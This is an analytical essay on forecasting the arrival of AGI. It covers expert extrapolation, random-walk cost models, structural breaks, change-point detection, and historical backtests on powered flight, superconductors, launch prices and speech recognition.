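Hanson's best answer to this kind of argument is in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (Hanson, 2015), his review of a book about automation. He noted that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while computers and other machines displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. He inferred that jobs differ greatly in how much computing power it takes to automate them, and lie fairly evenly along that range. Each tenfold increase in computing power would then automate about as many jobs as the last. If so, exponential growth in computing would produce slow, steady progress,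 and there is no reason to expect a large group of jobs to be automated at once.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that exponential inputs must produce an explosion of results, but it is a weaker defence of the 372 years. People do all of these jobs with the same kind of brain, and Carlsmith's median estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With good enough software, no job should need vastly more than that, so the even spread of jobs has to end somewhere. The record of steady progress covers only the jobs that machines have already taken, so it can't show whether the remaining ones are crowded together near the end.

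A later idea of Hanson's also undermines the inference. *Automation As Colonization Wave* (Hanson 2019) compares automation to settlers clearing land next to existing farms, because automating one task makes the surroundings of neighbouring tasks more regular, and so makes those tasks easier to automate. Hanson suggested that much of the automation we see comes from slowly putting existing technology to use. If so, the rate at which machines displace jobs mostly measures how quickly employers adopt technology, and it would stay steady for a while even if AI were improving very fast.

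Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also expect AGI to take decades, but they reject this kind of extrapolation in a podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. AI has automated so little of the economy that projecting that fraction forward gives a timeline of centuries. They prefer to count the new abilities AI has gained with each tenfold increase in computing power.

Hanson has since given a much earlier date than 2392. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he put his median for human-level AI at roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, and was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years. He again relied on a measure of adoption, arguing that the economy pays far less for AI than for human work and that AI's share had been rising very slowly.

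### The subfields in 2026

If each subfield had kept to the pace its expert reported, natural language processing would now be 33% of the way to human ability, and analogical reasoning 8.5%. The forecast for language was badly wrong. Language models now translate, summarise and answer questions about long documents at least as well as most people, and it is hard to think of a pure language task at which they do worse. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told Hanson that deeper question answering still had far to go.

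Progress on analogies has followed a similar pattern. Mitchell is known for Copycat, a program that solved puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" General-purpose language models now solve most puzzles of this type, although nobody designed them to.

The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences true and 8% relevant to what was happening. Commercial models now routinely describe short videos, though they still misread some images that any person would find easy. Timothy Meese's answer of 5% for early vision doesn't bear on this, because he studies human vision and may have meant progress in understanding how it works.

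Some of the other subfields are hard to score. Work on knowledge representation in the early 1990s aimed to write down facts and rules in a form that programs could reason with. Language models acquired much knowledge without anyone encoding it this way, so a method from outside the subfield has largely achieved its purpose. Hanson's rule of keeping to the original subfields prevents experts from selecting successes, but an expert who watches one approach advance slowly may not see another overtaking it.

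Wendy Hall said in 2013 that computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way in twenty years. Software can now hold a conversation with a student about almost any school subject. We don't yet know whether it teaches as well as a good human tutor, but the field has surely advanced by more than another 1%. Husfeldt's subfield is further behind, because models explain most things clearly but their explanations of their own answers don't always match how they reached them. Programs already solved constraint problems better than people before Hanson began asking, and they still do. David Kelley reported 5% for big data analysis, where AI agents now write and run much of the analysis.

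The pessimistic answers have held up best in robotics. Robots sort parcels and handle familiar objects in orderly surroundings, but they remain far from human dexterity in an ordinary kitchen. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again but still unloads the dishwasher. Dollar's figure of under 1% may have been about right for grasping up to 2014, and progress since then has probably been faster.

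The method therefore failed worst in the subfields that matter most for AGI, since AGI only has to perform cognitive tasks. Underestimating progress has remained common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress.

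### When progress can be measured

Hanson's scale relies on experts' subjective judgment. When a technology's price has been recorded over time, we can extrapolate more carefully and estimate the extrapolation's error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a method for doing this and tested it on 53 technologies, including transistors and beer.

They work with the logarithm of the cost, y, so that a constant percentage fall each year becomes a straight line. Their model is a random walk with drift:

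y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock of typical size K. Each shock shifts the starting point for every later year, whereas fitting a line through the data treats each departure from the line as temporary.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest value and add τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

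(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the drift from only m changes, since an error in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well. Taking the square root gives the typical error in multiples of K:

| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 16 past changes |
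| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14 | 7.2 |

Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, uncertainty about the drift contributes more than all the future shocks.

For the backtest, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead from each possible past date and using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks persisted, so an unusually good year tended to be followed by another. After they added this persistence to the model and chose its strength to fit the data, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well.

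Solar panels illustrate the difference between independent and persistent shocks. Their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, with a K of 0.15. If that trend continued, the price would fall by a further factor of five or six between 2013 and 2030. The chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 is between 1% and 2% if shocks are independent, but about 5% if they are persistent, which is the figure Farmer and Lafond give.

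The method assumes that drift, typical shock size and persistence stay constant for each technology. The backtest gives this some support. Forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors, up to the 16 years that most of the testing allowed. If the drift had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. The drift did change for some technologies, and Farmer and Lafond kept those cases in the data. They concluded that such breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

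However, they chose the 53 technologies from a set of 66 by dropping those without a statistically significant improvement over the whole record. The 13 they dropped included crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would keep improving, so the backtest probably makes steady progress look more dependable than it is. Even in this sample, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

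AGI has no price series to extrapolate. The method can forecast the cost of computing, or perhaps a test score on a suitable scale, but somebody still has to decide what level of either would correspond to AGI. An error in that decision can easily affect the forecast more than everything in the formula, as it did with Hanson's scale.

The formula also lets us estimate how far chance could have misled Hanson's experts. Suppose that a subfield advances at a steady average rate, and that its yearly shocks are about as large as its average yearly step, as is roughly typical of the technologies in the sample. Twenty years of observation then fix the average rate to within about 45% either way, with 95% confidence. If the subfield covered 5% of the distance in that time, the remaining 95% would take 380 years at the observed rate, with a range of about 260 to 690 years. Random variation could not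 reduce this to 40 years unless the experts' scale were wrong or the rate of progress changed.

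## How each method fails when the process changes

Every method so far assumes that the future will work like the past. Laplace's rule and similar rules assume that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its past speed. Davidson concedes that a constant chance is "of course unrealistic". An invented case shows how much this assumption matters, because we know the right answer in advance.

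### Sixty failures and a shift

Suppose that a field has no chance of success for sixty years because something essential is missing. Then somebody supplies it, and the hazard rate rises permanently to 10% a year. If that rate applies continuously, ten more years of failure have a probability of e^(−1), or 37%, so the true chance of success within ten years is 63%. Forecasters who know only the record get very different answers:

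| Method | Chance of success within ten years, at the shift | The same, after ten more failed years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True chance | 63% | 63% |
| Time-based rule | 14% | 13% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Counting computing power, if its growth triples at the shift | 33% | 25% |
| Counting computing power, if its growth doesn't change | 14% | 13% |

The time-based rule gives 10/(60 + 10), and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 10/(299 + 60 + 10). The rows on computing power use an assumed growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for sixty years, or 12 in total. If growth then triples, the next ten years add 6 more and the forecast is 6/(12 + 6). Counting an input helps when the change in the process affects how fast that input grows. If progress depended on a new idea instead, counting the input works no better than counting years.

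The forecasts in the last column are lower even though the true rate has stayed at 10%. Someone who knew the rate would learn nothing about the next year from a failed one. The methods treat the rate as fixed but unknown, so they count each failure as evidence that it is low. They also pool the ten new failures with the sixty old ones, which came from a process that no longer exists.

When an event happens repeatedly, new occurrences eventually correct this mistake. Sevilla and Erdil also apply their rule to large earthquakes in Chile, where fourteen had occurred since 1906. If such earthquakes became more common, the extra ones would soon raise the forecast. An AGI forecast is about the first arrival, so no observation could correct it before AGI arrives.

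A longer record doesn't help either, though it normally makes the rule safer to use. If the field in the example had failed for two hundred years before the shift, the time-based rule would give 5% instead of 14%.

Anyone who believes the process has changed has to reconsider the prior as well as the start date. Restarting the count at the shift, as Davidson did when he tried counting from 2000, isn't enough on its own. After only two failed years, the time-based rule would give 83%, which is far too high. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, restarting raises the forecast only from 2.7% to 3.2%, because the prior still describes a very hard problem. Changing the first-trial probability to 1/10 would give 53%.

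### A model with two rates

A better model would include from the start the possibility that the hazard rate shifts. Suppose it starts at zero and has a 2% chance each year of rising permanently to 10%. Let a = 0.02 be the yearly rate of the shift and h = 0.1 the hazard rate after it.

The field can reach year t without success in two ways. In the first, the shift hasn't come yet, which has probability e^(−at). In the second, the shift came at some earlier time s and the remaining t − s years all failed. Adding up the second possibility over every value of s gives

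∫₀ᵗ a·e^(−as)·e^(−h(t − s)) ds = a(e^(−at) − e^(−ht))/(h − a).

The total probability of no success by year t is therefore

S(t) = (h·e^(−at) − a·e^(−ht))/(h − a).

The chance of no success is 37.6% over sixty years and 30.8% over seventy. After sixty years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is therefore 1 − 0.308/0.376, or 18%.

We can get the same 18% by asking whether the shift has already happened. The first way of reaching year sixty has a probability of e^(−1.2), or 30.1%, which is 80% of the total of 37.6%. So there is a 20% chance that the shift has come and nobody has succeeded yet. In that case the chance of success within ten years is 63%. Otherwise it is 6.9%, because the shift would still have to come first. The average is

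0.20 × 63% + 0.80 × 6.9% = 18%.

This is close to the 14% from the time-based rule, but learning that the shift has happened raises the two-rate forecast to 63%. The time-based rule still gives 14%, because it has no way to take that information into account.

The two methods also respond differently to more failures. After another sixty failed years, the time-based rule would give 8%, while the two-rate model would still give 18%. In the two-rate model, each failed year makes it less likely that the shift has already happened, but also gives it another chance to happen. These effects balance when the probability of a past shift is a/h, or 20%, and after sixty years it is almost exactly that.

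The record can't show which kind of model is right. With a constant hazard rate of 1.63% a year, the probability of sixty failures is also 37.6%, so someone who started out equally confident in the two models would still be so after sixty years. Even after 120 years of failure, the odds would be only about 1.25 to 1 in favour of the constant rate.

The two-rate model is a sequence of two steps, so it resembles Davidson's models with several achievements. The forecasts of those models were also close to those of his main framework. The simple framework is therefore adequate for someone who sees only failures, but not once they can see that a step has been completed.

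The 2% is an assumption, and the forecast depends on it heavily:

| Yearly chance of a shift | Chance of sixty failures | Chance that the shift has come, after sixty failures | Chance of success within ten years | The same, if the shift is known to have come |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 78% | 5% | 5% | 63% |
| 2% | 38% | 20% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 10% | 49% | 39% | 63% |

The failures provide some evidence about the yearly chance of a shift. Sixty failures are eight times as likely if that chance is 0.5% as they are if it is 5%, so a forecaster who was unsure between these values should move towards the lower one. A sceptic can therefore still use the long record to argue that shifts are rare. But once a shift has happened, the forecast depends on the new hazard rate and no longer on how rare shifts are. Nobody could learn that rate from the sixty failures, and the 10% used here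 is only an assumption of the example.

### When progress has been measured

A record of measured progress is more informative because it can show a change of speed before anybody succeeds. Suppose a measure started at zero and rose by 0.05 a year for sixty years, then by 0.5 a year for five. It has risen by 5.5 in 65 years, an average of 0.085 a year. If the goal is 10, the remaining 4.5 will take 53 years at that average rate and nine at the recent rate.

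Economists call a lasting change in the process a structural break. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that breaks are the main reason economic forecasts fail badly. The most damaging kind changes the average level of the quantity being forecast. Forecasts then keep missing in the same direction until the forecaster revises the estimate of that level. Even a forecaster who knew the exact equation behind the old data would miss. By contrast, leaving relevant variables out of a model makes its forecasts less precise but doesn't bias them, as long as the averages stay the same.

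One remedy is to add the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In the example, somebody who predicts 0.05 and observes 0.5 has an error of 0.45, and so predicts 0.5 for the following year. Castle and colleagues tested this on British GDP growth from 2008 to 2011, using a model fitted to the previous fifty years. The correction reduced the typical error from 1.65 percentage points to 0.98. They describe such corrections as a form of insurance, because they can make forecasts worse when there is no shift to correct. Unemployment from 2009 to 2014 kept its earlier relationship with growth and interest rates despite the recession, and the correction raised one standard model's typical error from 0.90 points to 1.10.

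Another remedy is to use only recent data, but then chance has more influence on the estimate. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show that it can be best to keep some data from before a break, even when the date of the break is known. The older data bias the estimate towards the old rate but also make it less noisy. Keeping them makes most sense when the break is small and few observations have followed it.

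The example shows both sides of this trade-off. Suppose that a random shock affects each year's progress, and that the forecaster averages over one of three periods. These are the typical errors in the estimated yearly rate, which is really 0.5:

| Typical size of a yearly shock | Last 5 years | Last 10 years | All 65 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
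| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

When progress is fairly smooth, using the whole record gives a very poor estimate of the new rate. With shocks of 1.0, twice the new yearly rate, the five years since the shift are so noisy that using all 65 years gives a slightly better estimate, and the best estimate comes from adding about five years from before the shift to the five since. Even with shocks of 0.2, an estimate from five years is rough, with a 95% range of about 0.32 to 0.68 for the new rate, which puts the goal between seven and fourteen years away.

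It is less clear how often real breaks are large enough to matter. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting models on 60 economic series and found that breaks were important for forecasting in the vast majority, though no single way of handling them consistently worked best. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, used a narrower test, whether accounting for a particular break would improve the forecast. They found that breaks worth accounting for are much rarer than standard tests indicate, and that forecasters should ignore small ones. Statistical evidence of a break is therefore not enough reason to discard old data. Discarding it makes sense after a tenfold change in a smooth series, but probably not after a modest change in a noisy one.

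### Finding a shift in the data

The forecaster in the last table knew when the shift had happened. In practice someone has to detect it, and tuning any detection method to react faster also produces more false alarms.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe a standard procedure called CUSUM. Each observation gets a score, the logarithm of how much more likely it is after the change than before it. The procedure adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. They illustrate it with simulated data whose average rises at observation 500 by a tenth of the typical random variation, far too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1 it came at observation 112, long before anything had changed.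 (The delay of 60 was lucky. With a threshold of 2, the average delay for a change this small is over 200 observations.)

No procedure can avoid this trade-off. When false alarms are rare, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

|ln α|/D,

where α is the rate of false alarms per observation and D is the average score of an observation after the change. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore costs about 2.3/D more observations. For a change in an average, D is the square of the change divided by twice the square of the typical shock, so doubling the noise makes D four times smaller. Suppose that we accept one false alarm a century in the measured example, and that we know both rates in advance. A standard approximation puts the average delay at two years if the yearly shocks are 0.2, seven years if they are 0.5 and seventeen if they are 1.0.

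The procedure doesn't work on a record that contains only failures. A failed year is slightly less likely after the hazard rate has risen to 10% than before, so its score is −0.1. The total starts at zero and can't rise above it until somebody succeeds, so the procedure won't signal that AGI has become feasible until the day AGI arrives.

The other main approach gives a probability instead of an alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or resets to zero, and the user sets the probability of a reset in advance. The method then gives more weight to the run lengths that predicted the latest observation well. The forecast is an average over all possible run lengths, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose a data window. Just after a probable change,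 the forecast becomes more uncertain because it relies mostly on a few recent observations.

In a simplified version of the measured example, the forecaster knows both rates, assumes a 2% chance of a shift each year, and observes progress of exactly 0.05 in the old years and 0.5 in the new ones. If yearly shocks are typically 0.2, the probability that a shift has happened is 22% after one fast year, 79% after two and 98% after three. If shocks are typically 0.5, the probability is still only 44% after five fast years.

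Adams and MacKay also applied their method to the dates of coal-mining explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. This case is closer to AGI because the unknown quantity is the rate of an event. But explosions happened often enough to show a change in their rate. For AGI, evidence of a change has to come from something other than successes.

### The price of a false alarm

So far the example has punished forecasters who miss a real shift. Declaring a shift that hasn't happened can be just as costly. One way to compare the errors is to score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table gives the average penalty beyond what a forecaster with the correct probability would incur:

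| Forecast for the next ten years | Extra penalty if the shift has come (true chance 63%) | Extra penalty if it hasn't (true chance 7%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63%, declaring a shift | 0 | 0.32 |
| 18%, the two-rate model without news | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 14%, the time-based rule | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 2.7%, first-trial probability of 1/300 | 0.37 | Under 0.01 |

By this measure, wrongly declaring a shift is somewhat worse than using the time-based rule and missing one. A forecaster limited to 63% or 14% should choose 63% only if the probability of a shift is above about 57%. If any forecast is allowed, a forecaster who thinks a shift is 40% likely can give 0.4 × 63% + 0.6 × 7%, or 29%, which has a better expected score than either 63% or 14%.

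False alarms also accumulate over a long record. If they occur once every twenty years on average, the chance of at least one in sixty years is about 95%. The expert-systems boom of the early 1980s was probably one. Anyone who took it for a shift to a hazard rate of 10% a year would have given AGI a 63% chance of arriving within a decade. A sceptic can fairly ask what feature the latest alarm has that the earlier ones lacked.

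False alarms usually do less harm when the forecast is of a measured quantity. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 series for each of several situations. With 100 observations and no break, methods that looked for a break had squared errors at most about 3% larger than a method that used all the data. When a large break came three quarters of the way through, estimating its date and using only later data cut the squared error to 40% of what the full record gave. But in one situation, where the noise became four times as large and the underlying relationship didn't change, discarding the data before an apparent break made the squared error about 21% larger. A period of more triumphs and more disappointments in AI could mislead a forecaster in the same way.

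People are not naturally good at this balance. Massey and Wu proposed in *Detecting Regime Shifts* that people pay too much attention to the signals and too little to the system that produces them. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) tested whether experience corrects this. They asked 240 students to watch a computer draw red or blue balls from a bin. At each draw, the computer had a known chance of switching permanently to a second bin with more blue balls, and the students estimated the probability that it had switched. The task has the same structure as the two-rate model, and one version also used a 2% chance of switching.

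Suppose the chance of a switch is still 2% and the first two balls are blue. If blue balls are 1.5 times as common in the second bin as in the first, the probability that a switch has happened is 7%. If they are nine times as common, it is 65%. People's estimates tend to vary too little between such cases. They overreact when switches are rare and signals are weak, and underreact when switches are common and signals are strong. Twenty rounds with feedback reduced this pattern only modestly.

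This probably explains errors on both sides of the argument about AI. An impressive demonstration is weak evidence of a shift, because the field produced many of them in decades when AGI was out of reach, so people who treat one as proof are overreacting. But people who have learned to dismiss demonstrations may discount much stronger evidence just as heavily.

The squared penalty also treats the two errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in practical decisions. If being unprepared for a real shift would be four times as bad as preparing for one that hasn't happened, preparing is worthwhile once the probability of a shift passes 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. In the two-rate model, the probability is already about 20% after sixty failures and no other information. A person can therefore reasonably prepare for a shift while thinking it probably hasn't happened.

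### Signs to look for

The value of a sign depends on how much more likely it is after a shift than without one. Starting from the 20% probability in the two-rate model, a single sign has these effects:

| How many times as likely the sign is after a shift | Chance that the shift has come | Chance of success within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 33% | 26% |
| 5 | 55% | 38% |
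| 20 | 83% | 54% |
| 100 | 96% | 61% |

Sixty years of failure still leave enough uncertainty about whether the hazard rate has changed that one moderately good sign that it has can double the forecast. A forecaster who is certain that the rate has never changed will not raise the forecast for any such sign.

Predicting a shift before it happens is much harder than recognising one afterwards. Castle and colleagues list six requirements. The break has to be predictable, relevant information has to exist, and the forecaster has to have it in time. The forecasting model must already use that information, there must be a workable way to choose the model, and the resulting forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful. They suggest looking for what drives breaks separately from what drives ordinary changes. For AI, the most useful signs are ones that somebody can define before knowing the result:

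- A new method keeps improving as its inputs grow. Researchers can fit a curve to small systems, publish a prediction for one a hundred times larger, and then build it. If the improvement levels off early, the method is probably another dead end. Expert systems would probably have failed this test, because they needed so much expert labour to maintain.
- One method does well at many tasks that nobody designed it for. To check this, testers can write new tasks after the system is finished and compare it with programs built specially for them.
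- An input that limits progress starts to grow faster, as the computing power used to train AI models did around 2010. This is easy to measure, but it is a strong sign only if there is separate evidence that the input was the bottleneck.
- The field passes a threshold, such as the computing power of a brain, that somebody estimated from independent evidence before the breakthrough.
- Forecasts based on the old trend keep missing on the same side. If the errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, five in a row on one side would happen by chance only one time in sixteen.

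Investment and public excitement are much weaker signs, because both also rose during booms that didn't lead to AGI. Higher investment can still matter through the inputs it pays for, but input growth already measures those.

A single data point is rarely enough to establish any of these signs. Castle and colleagues point out that one surprising observation at the end of a series could be a break or a measurement error, and that the two require opposite corrections. If an AI system's test score jumps, the old trend may have ended, or the test questions may have leaked into its training data. A test with new questions can usually show which happened.

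Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. One sign that is five times as likely after a shift would raise the two-rate forecast from 18% to 38%, and a second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 55%. If the second sign merely follows from the first, the forecast should stay at 38%. For example, a method that improves with more computing power will attract money to buy more of it, so the faster growth in computing that follows is partly the same evidence.

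## Testing the methods on technologies that stalled

The sixty failures and the shift were hypothetical, but real technologies have failed or stood still for decades. A backtest applies a method to what people knew at the time and compares its forecast with what followed. Powered flight, superconductors, rocket launches and speech recognition advanced quickly after a stall, while commercial fusion power and supersonic passenger flight remain stalled. For each case, the time-based rule and a first-trial probability of 1/300 give a chance of success within ten years. Where somebody measured progress, extrapolation also gives a date or a level.

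### Powered flight

In 1799 the English landowner George Cayley engraved a silver disc with a design that had the main features of a modern aeroplane: a fixed wing, a tail and a separate means of propulsion. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903. By then, someone counting from Cayley's design would have seen 104 years of failure. The time-based rule would have given powered flight a chance of 10/(104 + 10), or about 9%, of arriving within ten years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given it a 2.4% chance.

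Cayley had no engine light enough to lift itself, so the early years of the record arguably hardly count. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal began making regular glides in 1891 and completed about 2,000 before a crash killed him in 1896. Counting from his first glides leaves only twelve years of failure, and the time-based rule gives 10/(12 + 10), or 45%. Both start dates are defensible, and the choice between them changes the forecast fivefold. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the choice hardly matters, since the later start date raises the forecast only to 3.1%.

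The Wrights had more information than either calculation uses, but Wilbur's forecast was still wrong. Their 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift that published tables had led them to expect. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville that year that "man would not fly for fifty years", but they flew two years later. His guess fell between the two median waits that the time-based rule gave in 1901, which were 102 years when counted from Cayley and ten when counted from Lilienthal.

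In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes, which showed them how to correct the lift tables. Their 1902 glider had the lift they expected, and they could control its pitch, roll and yaw. They then needed only an engine and propellers, and their mechanic built a 12-horsepower petrol engine in a few weeks. Anyone who watched and understood the 1902 glides would have had about fourteen months' warning of powered flight.

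Most people hadn't seen those glides. They had read about Samuel Langley, whose government-funded aircraft fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again nine days before the Wrights flew. After the first crash, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The record of failure couldn't support such a long forecast. Even counting from 1799, the time-based rule gives about a one in ten thousand chance of waiting a million years or more.

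### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, discovered in 1911, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (K), about four degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 the record had reached 23.2 K, an average rise of 0.31 K a year. An important practical goal was 77 K, the temperature at which nitrogen boils, because liquid nitrogen is a far cheaper coolant than liquid helium. At the average rate, the remaining 53.8 K would have taken about 175 years, until 2148.

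Nobody broke the record for the next thirteen years, so by early 1986 the average since 1911 had dropped to 0.25 K a year, which moved the date to about 2198. Theory also gave little reason to expect faster progress, since physicists understood the standard theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

Then Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who were working on oxides instead of the usual metal alloys, found a copper-based ceramic that was superconducting at about 35 K. The next year, a related ceramic reached 93 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier rate of progress at 0.41 K a year, even with the first ceramic included. At that rate, superconductors would have reached 77 K in 2088, about a century later than they did.

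The methods that count failures also did badly, though their errors were smaller. At the end of 1986, after 75 years, the time-based rule gave a 12% chance of reaching 77 K within ten years. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gave a 2.6% chance.

The first ceramic was only slightly above the old trend. It mattered because of its material, which exceeded a limit theorists had predicted in advance and belonged to a large family that few people had tested. Those were good reasons to discard the trend, but they came less than a year before the big advance.

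People who then extrapolated the new rate, which AI Impacts estimates at 5.7 K a year, made the opposite mistake. The record at ordinary pressure reached 133 K in 1993, and at that rate it would have reached room temperature in about 2021. Instead it stayed at 133 K for 33 years, according to the blog post *the ceiling*. In July 2023 a Korean team announced a room-temperature superconductor called LK-99, but other laboratories showed within weeks that it wasn't one.

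### The price of reaching orbit

Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, calculated in 2018 that the average price of launching a kilogram into low orbit had stayed at around $18,500 from 1970 to 2000. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew in 2010. By 2018 the company was advertising it at $62 million for up to 22,800 kg, or about $2,700 per kilogram, about a seventh of the earlier average.

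Extrapolating a flat price gives $18,500 for 2018 as well. Farmer and Lafond's formula also gives a margin of error. If launch prices varied from year to year about as much as solar panel prices, with a typical shock of 0.15, a forecast 18 years ahead based on 30 past changes would typically be off by a factor of about 2.3 either way. A fall by a factor of 6.8 would have had about a 1% chance, or somewhat more if shocks persisted, as they did in Farmer and Lafond's data.

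To use the time-based rule, we have to define success, here as a Western rocket that costs a fifth of the long-run average. In 2010, after 40 years without one, the rule gave a 20% chance of success within ten years. Using a first-trial probability of 1/300 instead gave 2.9%.

The word "Western" is there because some Russian and Ukrainian rockets were already selling for much less than the average in the 1990s. An observer who looked at the cheapest rocket instead of the average one would have known that physics didn't require the high price.

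The main change was in how people organised the work. NASA began paying private companies fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones, and SpaceX made most of its parts itself. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing a rocket like Falcon 9 in its traditional way would have cost about $4 billion, whereas SpaceX had spent about $300 million. Reuse came later, with SpaceX first landing a booster in December 2015 and first flying one again in 2017. Thirty years of flat prices therefore reflected how governments bought rockets more than how hard it was to build cheap ones.

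### Speech recognition

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested speech recognition on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. They measure the word error rate, which adds up the words a program gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divides by the number of words spoken. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, collected results that show the slowdown:

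| Year | Word error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1995 | 43% |
| 2000 | 19.3% |
| 2004 | 15.2% |
| 2015 | 8.0% |

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in his essay *Rest in Peas*. He wrote that accuracy had levelled off at 80% in 2001, and that more data or computing power no longer helped. The Pentagon's research agency had moved its money elsewhere, and the official American benchmark tests had stopped. He concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end, and that computers would need artificial intelligence before they could understand speech.

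The programmer Jeff Atwood agreed in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, though his article contained evidence against the claim. In 2004 a man had read a poem to his computer and got nonsense back. He tried again in 2008 after training the software on his voice for five minutes, and it got all but two words right. The trade magazine Speech Technology objected to Fortner's verdict. Its article *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* compared it to calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon.

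Fortner also missed IBM's 2004 result, which had about a fifth fewer errors than the best result of 2000, although the two were tested on different recordings. Progress did stall, but for less time and less completely than he thought.

Suppose that a forecaster in 2010 knew about the 15.2% and assumed no progress since. The goal is an error rate of 5.9%, which Microsoft later measured for professional transcribers. The forecast depends on which part of the record the forecaster uses, and on the scale:

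| Trend extrapolated from 2010 | Date of 5.9% errors |
| --- | --- |
| No change, as since 2004 | Never |
| Average percentage fall per year since 1995 | 2024 |
| Average fall in percentage points per year since 1995 | 2015 |

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a word error rate of 5.8%, a result Microsoft announced that October. Extrapolating the whole record therefore worked fairly well here, and the serious mistake was to extrapolate only the flat final six years. In the invented example, by contrast, the data were smooth and the forecaster did best by discarding the old years.

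The time-based rule's forecast again depends on the start date. In 1952, Bell Labs built a machine that recognised spoken digits. If we start counting then, the rule would have given human-level accuracy a 15% chance of arriving within ten years of 2010, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given it 2.7%. If we start from the first Switchboard result in the table, the rule's forecast rises to 40%.

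The breakthrough began in June 2010, a month after Fortner's essay appeared. George Dahl, a student from the University of Toronto, joined Microsoft as an intern and helped its researchers apply deep neural networks to speech (Chang, 2011, *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*). The idea dated from the 1980s, but other methods had overtaken neural networks. The Microsoft team made them work by training the network to identify thousands of very short fragments of sound directly, instead of the few dozen larger units used in earlier attempts. Graphics chips made the training fast enough. The new method cut errors by 16% on voice searches and by a third on telephone conversations, where the error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5% (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*).

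So Fortner was roughly right that the existing method was exhausted. More data and faster computers had stopped improving it, and he took this as evidence about speech recognition in general, but they improved the new method a great deal.

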